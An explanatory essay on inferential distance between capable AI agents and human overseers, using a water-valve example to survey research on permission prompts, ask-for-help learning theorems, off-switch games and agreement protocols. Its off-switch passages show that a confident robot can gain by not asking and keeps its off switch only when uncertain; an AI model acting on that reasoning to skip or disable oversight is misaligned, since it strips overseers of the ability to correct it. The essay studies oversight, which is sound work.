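# Inferential distance between a capable AI agent and its human overseer

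## What inferential distance is and how it arises when an AI asks for a decision

Inferential distance is the set of steps a listener has to absorb before a speaker can convey a conclusion to them. A step may be a concept the listener has never met, an observation they haven't seen, or an assumption they don't share. One sentence is enough when the distance is short, but the same sentence sounds arbitrary or even mad when the distance is long, however good the reasoning behind it. The term comes from writing about how people explain science. It also applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, changing files or operating equipment. Many agents ask a person for permission before taking a risky action. An agent may have good reasons for what it proposes and still be unable to explain them in the time the person has.

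### The oasis and the simplest explanation

The standard source is Eliezer Yudkowsky's short essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007). Yudkowsky, who writes on human reasoning and the risks of AI, begins with a band of hunter-gatherers. One of them finds an oasis and tells the others where it is. The listeners are one inferential step away, because they already know what an oasis is, why water is worth having and how to walk there, and need to learn only the location.

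His other example is a biologist who defends evolution by calling it the simplest explanation. This argument carries weight with a physicist, whose training includes a history, from Newton to Einstein, in which simplicity repeatedly proved a guide to the truth. Someone without that training, who has found simplicity of little use in office politics or car repair, finds the remark only mildly interesting. They decide that the biologist is infatuated with a pet theory, and the biologist decides that they are an idiot. According to the entry on the term at LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essay, such a listener doesn't know what counts as evidence or why some kinds count for more than others. The biologist would have to explain this before presenting the evidence for evolution.

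The biologist uses the same words with both listeners, so inferential distance depends on the person as well as the conclusion. A message that is clear to one reader can be many steps from what another already knows.

Yudkowsky's main claim is that explainers and listeners both expect the distance to be short. He writes that explainers who fail usually go back one step when they need to go back two or more, and that listeners assume anything true should be visible in one step. He recommends explaining step by step, starting from what the audience already knows or accepts.

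Yudkowsky also proposes a reason for the error. Our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, where all background knowledge was common knowledge. In such a band, anyone who made a claim with no obvious support really was a liar or a fool, and human instincts about explanation supposedly still fit that world. This is a conjecture, and Yudkowsky says only that he thinks it explains a lot, citing no experiment. Ordinary optimism about how long a task will take could produce the same mistake. The observation that people misjudge the distance doesn't depend on the evolutionary account, though it too rests on his experience of failed explanations rather than on measurements. The account could apply only to the human overseer, since an AI agent has no such ancestors.

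### Overseers and deference queries

An overseer is the person with the authority to approve, refuse or redirect what an agent does, and is often not a specialist. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that oversight now falls mostly on the agent's own users, who judge whether each step is safe while pursuing their own goals. They argue that to oversee an agent well, a user would have to assess every decision with an expert's knowledge of the task while keeping track of the agent's plan and what it has already done.

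A deference query is a request that the overseer decide, which the agent sends before it acts. (Formal models of asking for help call the overseer a mentor.) *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 test scenarios for AI agents, distinguishes such queries from requests for information. An agent that asks which of two files the user means lacks a fact that the user has. An agent that asks whether it may permanently delete a file wants permission, which it may need even when it has every fact. This difference matters for inferential distance because the person asked for permission has the authority to decide, while the agent may have most of the relevant knowledge. One of them needs both to really make the decision.

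Agents ask less often than their own judgments would suggest. Pochampally tested ten models, and every one stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task with tools than when only judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Agents do ask more often on harder tasks. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, Anthropic found that as tasks became more complex, its coding agent paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Users are presumably also least likely to already have the background for those tasks.

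An overseer can answer a request without understanding it. Approving it then still leaves the decision with the agent, and refusing it blocks the action whatever its merits. Asking is useful only if the overseer would answer a bad request differently from a good one.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* by having 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In their leading example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Later the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is a permitted recipient and the file name looks harmless, but several steps earlier the agent copied raw invoice rows into that file. Volunteers who saw only a short description of each action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and scored 57.1% on comprehension. Those who saw the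 user's original instruction, the relevant history and a statement of the combined effect approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests and scored 81.7% on comprehension.

The better-informed group also approved slightly fewer of the safe requests, 85.8% compared with 91.7% for the group with the bare prompt. But the gap between its approval rates for safe and unsafe requests was wider, at about 62 percentage points compared with 37. These figures are rough because each interface had 20 unpaid volunteers. Much of the improvement seems to come from simply having the facts, since volunteers who got the same facts as a plain chronological log approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests.

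Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it puts to them. Most prompts are harmless, so the 97% proves little by itself. In a more telling test, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their prompts, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. However, the testers had no project of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check.

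Inattention probably explains much of that result. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) varied how closely they watched their agents depending on time, fatigue, trust, and how risky the task felt. But they also understood the agents mainly through what they could see, and a permission prompt shows very little. A plan contains more of the reasoning, which may partly explain why users push back on plans much more often.

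Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (July 2026 version) requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets overseers understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Correct interpretation is harder to provide than a stop button because it depends on what the overseer already knows.

### A valve in a water network

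Suppose an AI agent runs a city's water network. It asks the duty operator for permission to close a main valve, which would leave one district without water for an hour, and it needs an answer within ten minutes.

The operator is competent. They know that the valve shuts the district's pipes off from the trunk main, the large pipe that feeds the city, and that too much pressure bursts pipes. They also know the normal pressure range, the pump schedule and the map of the district. Given what they know, the request looks like a mistake. The gauges show normal pressure, so nothing seems about to burst, and the map shows which streets would lose their water.

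The agent's conclusion rests on seven further items, and the operator has none of them:

- (A) Stopping a flow abruptly sends a pressure wave along the pipe. Moving water has momentum, and when something blocks it the pressure jumps.
- (B) Such waves reflect, for instance at a closed end, and add up where they meet.
- (C) Small waves that arrive at the right moments build into a large one, much as well-timed pushes build up the motion of a swing.
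- (D) The network's log shows a wave every 40 seconds.
- (E) The height of the wave has doubled over the last three cycles.
- (F) At that rate the trunk main will burst in about 14 minutes.
- (G) An hour without water in one district is better than days without it across the city.

Some of these are ideas, some come from the log, and the last is a priority. Each is an inferential step, an item the operator can understand from what they know when they reach it.

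The gauges look normal because the wave is still small. It doubles every three 40-second cycles, or every two minutes, so if it keeps growing at this rate, it will double seven times in 14 minutes and end up 128 times as high. A ripple of 0.05 bar, which nobody would notice on a gauge, would become a surge of 6.4 bar. By the time the operator could see the danger on the screen, most of the 14 minutes would be gone.

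Without the missing items, the operator can't understand the deadline either. The agent needs an answer within ten minutes because it needs the remaining four to close the valve slowly. Closing it quickly would itself send a large wave down the main. An operator who lacks item A can't see why the agent can't wait until minute thirteen and then act quickly.

If the agent writes that the trunk main is at risk and that it needs to close the valve, it has done what the biologist did. If it adds that it forecasts a burst in 14 minutes, it has gone back one step, and the operator will reasonably reply that the pressure is normal. The operator cannot see any support for the forecast until someone explains the waves.

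The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as a high-risk safety component, so an agent that reads those pressures and closes valves would very probably count as high-risk too. *Article 14* will apply to systems in this class from 2 December 2027.

In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies and seven partner agencies advise operators of industrial control systems to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They also think that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems. An agent under those rules has to ask a human for a decision. But the agencies warn that staff may misinterpret an AI system's output, and they call it an open question whether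 current tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate in such settings.

### Ignorance, distrust and poor wording

An operator who refuses because of inferential distance can look just like one who refuses for a more ordinary reason, and the remedies differ.

Ignorance of a fact is the easiest kind to fix. If the person on duty were a hydraulic engineer who had worked with pressure waves for years and just hadn't looked at the log, the agent could report a wave every 40 seconds that has doubled in three cycles, and the engineer could work out most of the rest unaided, as in the oasis example. The same report would help the actual operator very little, because a wave every 40 seconds is alarming only to someone who knows that waves can build.

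Explaining the reasoning doesn't resolve distrust. An operator might follow all seven steps and still suspect that a sensor is faulty or that somebody has tampered with the agent. Going over the argument again won't help, but a reading from a second sensor might. Trust can also hide inferential distance. An operator who thinks highly of the agent may approve at once without following any of the steps, and then nobody notices the distance until the agent is wrong.

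One way to test whether a message is badly written is to show it to a colleague who already has all seven items. If the colleague can't follow it, the wording is at fault. If the colleague follows it easily but the operator doesn't, better wording won't be enough, and the message has to supply the missing items.

In a real control room, these problems occur together. Yudkowsky says that an unsupported claim makes the speaker look crazy, so inferential distance that nobody addresses tends to lead to distrust. Pointing out the distance can also backfire because, according to LessWrong, most people take offence when told that the gap is too wide for a proper explanation.

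The example specifies the seven items the operator lacks. In practice, neither the agent nor its overseer has such a list. How could anyone find out how many steps separate the agent's conclusion from what the overseer already believes? Does that number grow as AI systems become more capable? And what should the agent and the operator do if explaining the steps would take more than ten minutes?

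## What agents that ask for help assume about the person they ask

Several theorems show that an agent can learn to act well in a dangerous setting by asking a person, called the mentor, what to do, and that it will need to ask less and less often. These theorems are a large part of the mathematical case for building agents that ask. None of them requires the mentor to understand why the agent is asking. The mentor supplies an action, and the agent learns from it.

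### How a pessimistic agent decides when to ask

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give an explicit rule. Their agent is an idealised reinforcement learner, a program that chooses actions to collect as much reward as it can over time. It doesn't know how its surroundings work, so it keeps a large collection of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any sequence of actions. It gives each model a probability and revises these probabilities as observations come in. It also keeps a collection of mentor-models, which are guesses about how the mentor chooses actions, and revises their probabilities only when the mentor acts.

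At every time step the agent does the following:

1. It takes world-models in order of probability until their total exceeds a fixed share, β. With β = 0.95 it leaves out only the least likely models, which together hold less than 5% of the probability.
2. It works out what each possible plan would be worth under each of these models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and keeps the lowest figure for each plan. It prefers the plan whose lowest figure is highest. That figure is the worst-case value, Y.
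3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor's choices would be worth in that world. This is the estimate of the mentor's value, X.
4. It draws a random positive number, Z, and hands the decision to the mentor if X > Y + Z. It also does so whenever Y = 0. Otherwise it follows its own plan.

Because of Z, the agent is more likely to ask when the mentor might do much better than its own worst case.

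The agent that runs the water network could apply this rule to the valve. Suppose it has three world-models, with these invented figures:

| World-model | Probability | Value of closing the valve | Value of leaving it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wave dies away | 60% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| The wave grows and the main bursts | 37% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| The wave dies away, but closing the valve ruins the network for good | 3% | 0 | 0.9 |

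With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the two most likely models, which cover 97% of the probability. At worst, closing the valve is worth 0.8 and leaving it open is worth 0.1, so the agent plans to close it and Y = 0.8. Suppose it then samples the world in which the wave dies away and an operator who leaves the valve alone, so X = 0.9. If Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, it is below X − Y = 0.1 only 5% of the time, so the agent will probably close the valve without asking.

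With β = 0.99, the agent has to consider the ruined network too. Closing the valve is now worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent prefers to leave it open, and Y drops to 0.1. With the same draw, the agent now asks a question 40% of the time.

The rule does take some account of how good the mentor is. If the agent had drawn the same operator but the world in which the main bursts, X would have been 0.1 and the agent would not have asked at either setting. So an agent that expects its mentor to misjudge a situation has less reason to ask. The exception is when Y = 0, meaning that every plan could be worth nothing. The agent then hands over the decision however badly it expects the mentor to choose.

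### What the proofs guarantee

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least about as well as the mentor and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. Their proofs assume that the agent's collections include the true world and the mentor's true way of choosing. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a coin, although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent ends up picking heads more than half the time.

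The paper also proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause an event that has never happened before, such as the destruction of the network, though the mentor still might. The designers don't have to describe the event, provided that it isn't too complex for the agent's world-models to detect. The agent's collection of models then includes one that matches the true world until the event occurs and gives zero reward afterwards. As long as the agent keeps considering that model, anything that triggers the event has a worst-case value of zero.

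The chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability the agent initially gave the model that predicts disaster. If w is one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 to keep the bound at 1%. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor make many of the early decisions would help, because it raises the probability of the true model. But nobody could compute this agent's choices in a complex setting, and the performance theorems describe the long run without specifying how long that is.

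A companion paper explains why an agent would want a mentor at all. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that are guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. Unless it loses the ability to destroy itself, one of the things it tries eventually will. (The proof assumes that the agent can't reach a state of almost perfect reward forever.)

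An alternative agent, called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. It measures expected learning by how far its probabilities would shift if the mentor acted for the next few steps. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it defers goes to zero. In the limit, its reward is at least as high as the mentor's, even if the mentor is far from optimal.

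Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that imposed a heavy, permanent penalty. Mentee deferred to its mentor on 6.7% of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Since the traps' locations were the one thing Mentee didn't know, it had nothing to explain to the mentor. In the valve example, by contrast, only the agent can see the trap.

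### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Another group of results doesn't use probabilities over whole worlds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that must avoid catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these chances is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never sees these chances and learns only from what the mentor does.

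Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. This is because situations may divide into many small regions, and knowing the right action in one may not help the agent find the right action in another. The agent then has to guess in every region where it hasn't asked.

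The agent can do better under two conditions. First, the mentor's policy must be simple enough for standard methods to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. Second, the problem must allow local generalisation, which means that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The safety lost by reusing the action is at most a constant times the distance between the situations. The agent follows its best guess at the mentor's policy, but asks for help whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. The rate of asking then falls to zero, and so does the gap between the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's.

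That paper left open whether an agent could also collect high reward when some actions are irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can. The proof compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and acts independently. This is a strict standard, because an agent that ruins everything on the first step gets no credit for doing the best it can afterwards. Even so, the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking both go to zero.

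The agent may take a very long time to start asking for help only rarely. Plaut and colleagues' worst-case limit on the number of queries over T steps grows like T raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, an agent at that limit would ask on about 3% of a million steps with one dimension and about 53% with ten. With ten dimensions, getting down to 5% would take around 4 × 10²⁸ steps. A real agent might ask far less often. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

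### A mentor who never needs an explanation

In both of Plaut's papers, the mentor is a fixed function from the current situation to an action. Cohen and Hutter let the mentor's choice depend on the whole history and be partly random. Either way, the answer always arrives within the time step. The agent cannot explain its question, and the mentor never asks what it means. The only penalty for asking is that the query count rises by one.

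This set-up leaves out inferential distance, but its effects remain in the mentor's answers. The operator's policy is to leave the valve open when the gauges look normal. If the agent asks, it gets that answer and leaves the valve open, and the main bursts. Measured against the mentor, the agent has made no mistake. The kind of agent Plaut's group describes learns only from the mentor's actions, so it might leave the valve open next time without asking. Cohen and Hutter's agent also sees rewards, so it could discover that the operator was wrong, but perhaps only after a main has burst.

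Plaut and colleagues acknowledge how much depends on the mentor. They think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where none exists "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether." The advice is sensible, but it treats safety as a fixed property of the person. The operator is an unsafe mentor about this valve but would be a safe one if given the seven missing items. A guarantee that the agent will match the mentor is therefore much more useful if someone first gives the mentor the missing information.

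Explaining would also break the assumption of a fixed mentor. An operator who has learned how pressure waves build up will answer the same question differently the next time. Cohen and Hutter's history-dependent mentor could in principle learn, but their agent doesn't choose its actions to teach the mentor.

Most research on learning to defer, in which a classifier passes some cases to a human expert, assumes that the expert's reliability is constant, according to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026). The system in that paper instead uses the expert's recent record to adjust for changes in reliability caused by things like fatigue. It adapted better than earlier methods in tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. The system can learn when the expert is likely to be wrong, but it doesn't help the expert make better judgments.

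A mentor's ignorance makes asking safer in one way. Cohen and Hutter observe that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions and still never carry it out, because it is too complicated to do by accident. This favours asking "what would you do?" over "may I do this?" Real agents mostly ask for permission, and people can approve things they would never have thought of doing, as many volunteers did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. But the protection works only if the ordinary course of action is safe, and at the valve the ordinary course is to do nothing.

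### Which decisions reach the mentor

A mentor may be very reliable in general but much less reliable on the questions the agent asks. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 decisions and asks about 50, of which 40 lie outside the mentor's background. The mentor is right 95% of the time on the 960 familiar decisions and 60% of the time on the 40 unfamiliar ones.

On the 50 decisions the agent asks about, this mentor is right 67% of the time on average, getting 9.5 of the 10 familiar cases and 24 of the 40 unfamiliar ones. A test on all 1,000 decisions would make the mentor look more trustworthy. The expected score would be 93.6%, with 912 right answers on the 960 familiar cases and 24 on the 40 unfamiliar ones.

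According to the theorems, the agent should become more self-sufficient. If it learns to handle the ten familiar cases alone, it asks only 40 questions, and the mentor's accuracy on them drops to 60%. So the agent can ask fewer questions, which counts as success under the theorems, and get worse answers. If the agent could instead supply what the mentor lacks, and so raise accuracy on the 40 cases to 95%, it would get 14 more right answers. The mentor's accuracy over all 1,000 decisions would rise only from 93.6% to 95%.

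All this depends on how often the cases that are hard for the agent are also hard for the mentor. The mentor would get 93.6% of the agent's questions right if they were a random sample of all its decisions, but they probably aren't. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes learning to defer as passing difficult cases to the expert. These cases are difficult for the machine but may be easy for a person, who might readily recognize a blurred photograph that defeats a classifier. The overlap in difficulty is probably largest when a case is hard because it is rare, since the mentor won't have seen many like it either. It should also be large when the agent already knows most of what the mentor knows, because the mentor will find few of its remaining questions easy.

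### When the agent is unsure what people want

Many questions don't depend on the mentor's technical background. An agent may fully understand a situation but be unsure which outcome people prefer. The mentor is then the best person to ask, and the inferential distance is short.

Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports Anthropic's breakdown of why its coding agent stops to ask. The agent was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, gathering diagnostic information in 21% and clarifying a vague request in 13%. Users can clarify their own requests and can often supply the diagnostic information. It is harder to say whether they can choose well between approaches. Some of these choices are matters of taste, but for others a user may need to know a good deal of engineering to understand the consequences.

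*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the favourable case, in which the human knows what they want and the robot aims to do it but is unsure what it is. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it. Suppose the action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 1 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 7, because the human stops the action whenever it would be bad. The paper proves that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

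Waiting is worth less if the human can't judge the proposal well. If they make the right call only 60% of the time, like the mentor on unfamiliar cases, waiting is worth 1.8, barely more than acting at once. If the robot is also 90% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 7 and waiting only 4.6, so the robot does better by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They argue that it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the toddler could hardly understand what was wrong with the car's driving, let alone respond properly.

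Inferential distance can therefore weaken an agent's incentive to ask at all. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that, when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. This is worrying because the agent's confidence may be misplaced, and its overseer may be the only one who can catch the error. The agent can also easily mistake an overseer who can't follow its reasoning for one who is wrong.

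Often the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) gives an example in which a human wants to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the AI knows which version the deletion code was written for. The average payoff is 1 if the AI always waits for approval, and 1.75 if it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. On the wrong system, the older code does little harm, but the newer code could crash the computer.

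Garber and colleagues also prove that one side can safely make every decision alone if it knows everything relevant that the other side knows, or if the other side can tell it everything. Their model assumes that humans are perfectly rational and understand whatever they receive, so sending the operator the agent's whole log might not be enough in practice. The operator could read every line and still not know that waves add up.

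The agent could ask only about the priority, which is whether an hour without water in this district is better than days without it across the city. The operator could answer that in seconds, and may know something the agent doesn't, such as that a dialysis clinic in the district can't go an hour without water. But the operator would have to take the other six items on trust, and if the agent is wrong about the wave, the district will lose water for nothing even if the operator's answer about priorities is sound.

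## Missing concepts, missing evidence and unstated premises

The seven items that the operator lacks are of three kinds, and each kind needs something different from the agent.

Items A to C, on how pressure waves arise and build, are concepts that someone has to teach the operator, probably with an example such as the swing. Items D to F, the pattern in the log and the forecast of a burst in about 14 minutes, are evidence and conclusions drawn from it. The agent can show the operator the log, or someone the operator trusts can vouch for it. Item G, which puts the whole city's supply ahead of one district's, is a premise, an assumption or priority that the conclusion depends on. The agent can state it in one sentence, but the operator then has to accept or dispute it, because the log can't show whose supply should come first.

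The forecast in item F follows from the log only if the wave keeps doubling every two minutes and the main can't withstand a wave 128 times as high as the present one. An engineer might doubt the first premise, since friction takes energy out of a wave and its growth can level off. If the agent reports only the 14 minutes, the operator doesn't see that premise and can't object to it.

### Mistaking one gap for another

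In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) distinguish people who evaluate the same thing differently from people who represent it differently. They argue that overlooking differences in representation can cause efforts to resolve a conflict to fail or even backfire.

This could easily happen at the valve. The operator says they see no sign of a problem, which sounds like a request for data, so the agent sends the log. The operator doesn't know that waves can build, so they see a faint, regular ripple, conclude that a sensor is noisy, and find the agent less credible. The agent could also take the refusal as a sign that the operator cares more about the district than the city, and start arguing for item G, which the operator never disputed.

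An agent can also waste time by explaining concepts its overseer already knows. If it spends six of its ten minutes explaining pressure waves to a hydraulic engineer, it has only four left for the log, which is all the engineer needed.

An overseer who disputes an agent's premise about values can easily seem to disbelieve its factual claims. In the earlier calculation, closing the valve was worth 0.8, and leaving it open was worth 0.9 if the wave died away and 0.1 if the main burst. Suppose the agent and the operator both put the chance of a burst at 37%, and ignore the small chance that closing the valve does damage. Leaving it open is then worth 0.63 × 0.9 + 0.37 × 0.1, or about 0.60, so the agent recommends closing it. But suppose the operator thinks cutting off a district is worse than the agent assumes, and values closing the valve at only 0.5. The operator will refuse, even though they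 agree with the agent about every fact.

Under the agent's values, closing the valve is right whenever the chance of a burst is above 12.5%, but under the operator's values the chance has to be above 50%. If the agent takes the operator's refusal as doubt about its forecast, it will send more evidence, which won't help unless it raises the estimated chance above 50%.

### Why missing evidence can be cheap to make up

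An agent doesn't have to show all its evidence to change someone's mind. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people with the same prior probabilities must have the same current probability for an event if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Prior probabilities are the ones they would hold before receiving any evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the two figures, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The result holds even if they have different evidence and reveal none of it.

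The proof starts from the smallest set of possible situations that both people commonly know contains the true one. In every situation in this set, the first person assigns the event the same probability, q₁, so the event's average probability over the whole set is also q₁. The same reasoning applied to the second person gives q₂. Since both averages use the same set and the same prior, q₁ and q₂ are equal.

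Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where all biases start out equally likely. One person tosses it once, gets heads, and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other tosses it once, gets tails, and puts the chance at 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each person makes several tosses and neither knows how many the other made, they may have to keep exchanging revised figures until they agree, because a figure of 2/3 could come from one toss or from four.

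An opinion can replace evidence in this way because it summarises what its holder knows, as the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson point out in a passage quoted by Econlib. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) extends the result to approximate common knowledge, showing that large disagreements remain impossible.

Aumann didn't say how long the conversation would take, but Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* proves a limit for reaching approximate agreement. Two people with a common prior take turns announcing their current estimate of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the main will burst. After at most 1/(δε²) messages, their estimates are within ε of each other, except with probability δ.

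The proof tracks the average square of the estimates over all possible situations. As long as there is a probability of at least δ that the two estimates differ by more than ε, each message raises this average by more than δε². The average can't exceed 1, which limits how many such messages there can be. With ε = δ = 0.1, each message adds more than 0.001, so within 1,000 messages the probability that the estimates differ by more than 0.1 falls below 0.1.

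An exact estimate could have infinitely many digits, so Aaronson also analysed a version with two-bit messages. The speaker says only whether their estimate is high, medium or low compared with what an outsider who had heard only the conversation would guess. The number of messages is still of the order of 1/(δε²). However, the constant in the proof, which Aaronson didn't try to reduce, is 3,072, and this raises the upper bound to about three million messages.

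These bounds don't depend on how much either party knows. For a purely evidential gap, the limit on messages is the same whether the agent's log holds a thousand readings or a billion. A thousand messages in ten minutes would still mean one every 0.6 seconds, but that is a worst case, and the valve decision needs much less precision. With ε = δ = 0.25, the limit on messages that state exact estimates is 64, or about one every nine seconds. If the agent finished at 90%, the operator would probably be at 65% or above, which would justify closing the valve even on the operator's own values.

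Exchanging opinions is also not always a substitute for showing the evidence, because two people can agree too early. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example, which can be adapted to a water network where a fault occurs exactly when one of two backup valves is open and the other is shut. The agent knows the position of one valve, the operator knows the position of the other, and each valve is as likely to be open as shut. Both put the chance of a fault at 50%, so they agree at once. If they had told each other the positions, they would have known for certain whether there was a fault.

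### What goes wrong when concepts or priors differ

These theorems rely mainly on the common prior. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) derives agreement from four conditions. Three apply to each person separately: they reason consistently with conditional probabilities, are certain what their own beliefs are, and take account of anything they treat as certain. The fourth is that two people who look at the same situation form the same probabilities.

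The agent and the operator fail the fourth condition because the operator would still think a burst unlikely even with the complete log. This suggests a rough way to test whether a gap is purely evidential, by showing both sides the same evidence and seeing whether they still disagree.

A common prior would already include the missing concepts. Aaronson observes that it would settle in advance how to read an ambiguous sentence and how to weigh any piece of evidence. Even before the agent mentioned it, an operator who shared the agent's prior would have given some probability to waves building up and bursting the main, but the operator at the valve has never considered the possibility. *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* (2025) points out that in the usual model everyone assigns probabilities to the same collection of events, and that people whose languages are only partly translatable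 would need a broader model. So the agent can't use the theorems to work out how long it will take to teach items A to C. The theorems apply only once the operator has learned those items, and only if the operator and the agent also weigh evidence alike.

Aaronson gives an example of how differently ideal reasoners behave from real people. Bob puts the chance of an event at 5%, and Alice says 90%. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, with no extra weight for his original view. An operator who moves only from 2% to 5% after hearing an agent's forecast of 90% isn't necessarily being stubborn, because they may have no reason to think that the agent's figure summarises evidence they would find convincing.

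*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026; first appeared in 2025) analyzes how many messages N people and AI agents need to exchange to agree on M questions when they don't start with a common prior. They first exchange messages until their beliefs are compatible with a single prior, then proceed much as in Aaronson's procedure. This takes at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states of the world that matter to a question.

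D, the number of possible states, can make the total very large. A network of 30 valves, each open or shut, has 2³⁰ possible states, or about 1.07 billion. For one question and two parties, with ε = δ = 0.1, the first term of the formula is then about 4.3 billion and the second is about 1.3 million, leaving out a constant in each. Adding one more valve doubles the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

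Nayebi also proves a lower bound for a class of protocols that first build a common prior and in which no single bit can shift the probabilities very much. In the worst case, the communication they require must grow with D multiplied by the distance between the priors. Teaching a real operator probably takes less communication than these figures suggest, because the worst case allows two priors to differ in any way, whereas the operator's differs from the agent's mainly because of three missing ideas. One good explanation of how waves build could correct the operator's expectations about millions of states at once. The analysis also assumes that both sides have the same list of possible states, so it doesn't cover an operator who lacks the concepts needed to describe some of them.

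*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for a common prior by relying on track records. Its main example is a doctor working with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor has information the model lacks, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The two take turns making predictions, and both must be calibrated within the conversation. For instance, on the days when the doctor predicts 40% and the model then predicts 70%, the outcome must occur about 70% of the time. Given enough days, their predictions come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. On the days when they reach this agreement, their final predictions are also more accurate than their first ones.

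If they exchange only recommended actions, the limit falls to 1/(εδ), which is 100 rounds for ε = δ = 0.1. They stop when each considers the other's recommendation at most ε worse than their own. This seems to suit an operator, who may find it easier to say "leave it open" than to give a probability. However, both sides have to judge actions by the same values, so they must already have settled item G. The protocol also needs a long record of similar cases. If a city has had only one trunk main burst in 20 years, nobody can tell whether its operator's predictions about bursts are calibrated.

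### Whether argument can settle a premise

An agent can state a premise without giving the listener anything to assess. *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin 2005, first published in 1985) describes a trick that makes any argument logically valid by adding the premise that if the stated facts are true, the conclusion follows. The agent could say that if a burst is 14 minutes away, the operator should close the valve. Anyone who doubted the conclusion would doubt this premise too. Fogelin recommends looking for the principle behind the argument, which often turns out to be false once someone spells it out. Item G is a principle of this sort, because the operator can test it against other cases, such as a district with a hospital.

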